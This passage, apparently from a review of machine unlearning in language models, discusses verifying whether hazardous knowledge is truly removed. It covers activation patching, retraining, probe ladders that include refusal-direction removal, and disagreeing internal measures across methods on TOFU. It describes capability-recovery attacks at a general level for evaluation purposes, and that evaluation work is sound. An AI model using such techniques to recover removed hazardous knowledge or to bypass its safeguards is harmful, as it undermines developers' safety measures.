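This is a good objection to trained classifiers and decoders. It is weaker against patching, because the depth score depends on whether a working model can turn the copied states into the right answer. Kim and colleagues' reversed version is especially convincing here, since the model that produced the answers had never learned them. But they copied the states from the original model, so their experiment shows how answers form, not what remains after unlearning.

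Even patching shows only that another model can use the information. Retraining tests whether the unlearned model can be made to use it, and the deep and shallow groups in Song and colleagues' experiment differed greatly on this test. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that the necessary change can be very small. In a very small network, a useful signal survived just below the threshold at which a unit becomes active, and restoring one number partly exposed it. The paper does not claim that language models work the same way.

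How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of unlearning. A readable trace counts as a failure under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, even if no one can exploit it. But a developer worried about weapons can tolerate a trace that doesn't help anyone recover the capability.

### Checking a ladder against internal measures

The natural way to validate a ladder of probes would be to compare the lowest rung that recovers the capability in each model with that model's internal score for residual knowledge. Published comparisons mostly cover a single rung, retraining. Goel and colleagues also tried removing the direction in the hidden states associated with refusal. The success of this technique correlated with residual knowledge at 0.45 to 0.56, a weaker correlation than fine-tuning showed in every model family. These comparisons don't show whether rewording, worked examples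 and translation belong in a particular order.

Internal measures would also have to agree on which models were more deeply unlearned. For individual methods they often don't.

| Method, on TOFU | Depth score of one chosen version (1 = erased) | Median J-Access (0 = erased) | Residual knowledge in bits (0 = erased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
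| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

A different method comes first on each measure, and RMU is best on one and worst on another. The studies used different versions of each method and different model sizes, so the table doesn't contradict the correlation of −0.72 between the first two measures. But a tester who wanted to confirm a ladder's ranking of these methods could probably find an internal measure that matched it.

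J-Access also can't confirm a ladder's results for individual facts. A ladder can record the rung at which each fact returns, but J-Access could not predict which facts would return at all. At most, it could help check an average for the whole model.

Testers have no retain model for hazardous knowledge, but they may still be able to rank models by how deeply they were unlearned. Lee and colleagues ranked their 150 models without the retain model, using only the fall caused by each unlearned model's states, and the ranking correlated at 0.994 with the full score. Such a ranking can't show whether any model has reached the level of one that never learned the subject. The comparison also covered only TOFU's invented authors, and nobody has yet shown that the correlation holds for knowledge from pretraining.

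Internal measurements are more useful for proving a ladder wrong than for proving it right. If a model fails every rung but patching still recovers the answers, the ladder has missed knowledge that remains in the model. If internal measurements also find nothing, the knowledge may still be there, because a weak method of reading the model's internals can miss it just as a weak prompt can, as the simple classifiers did with RMU.
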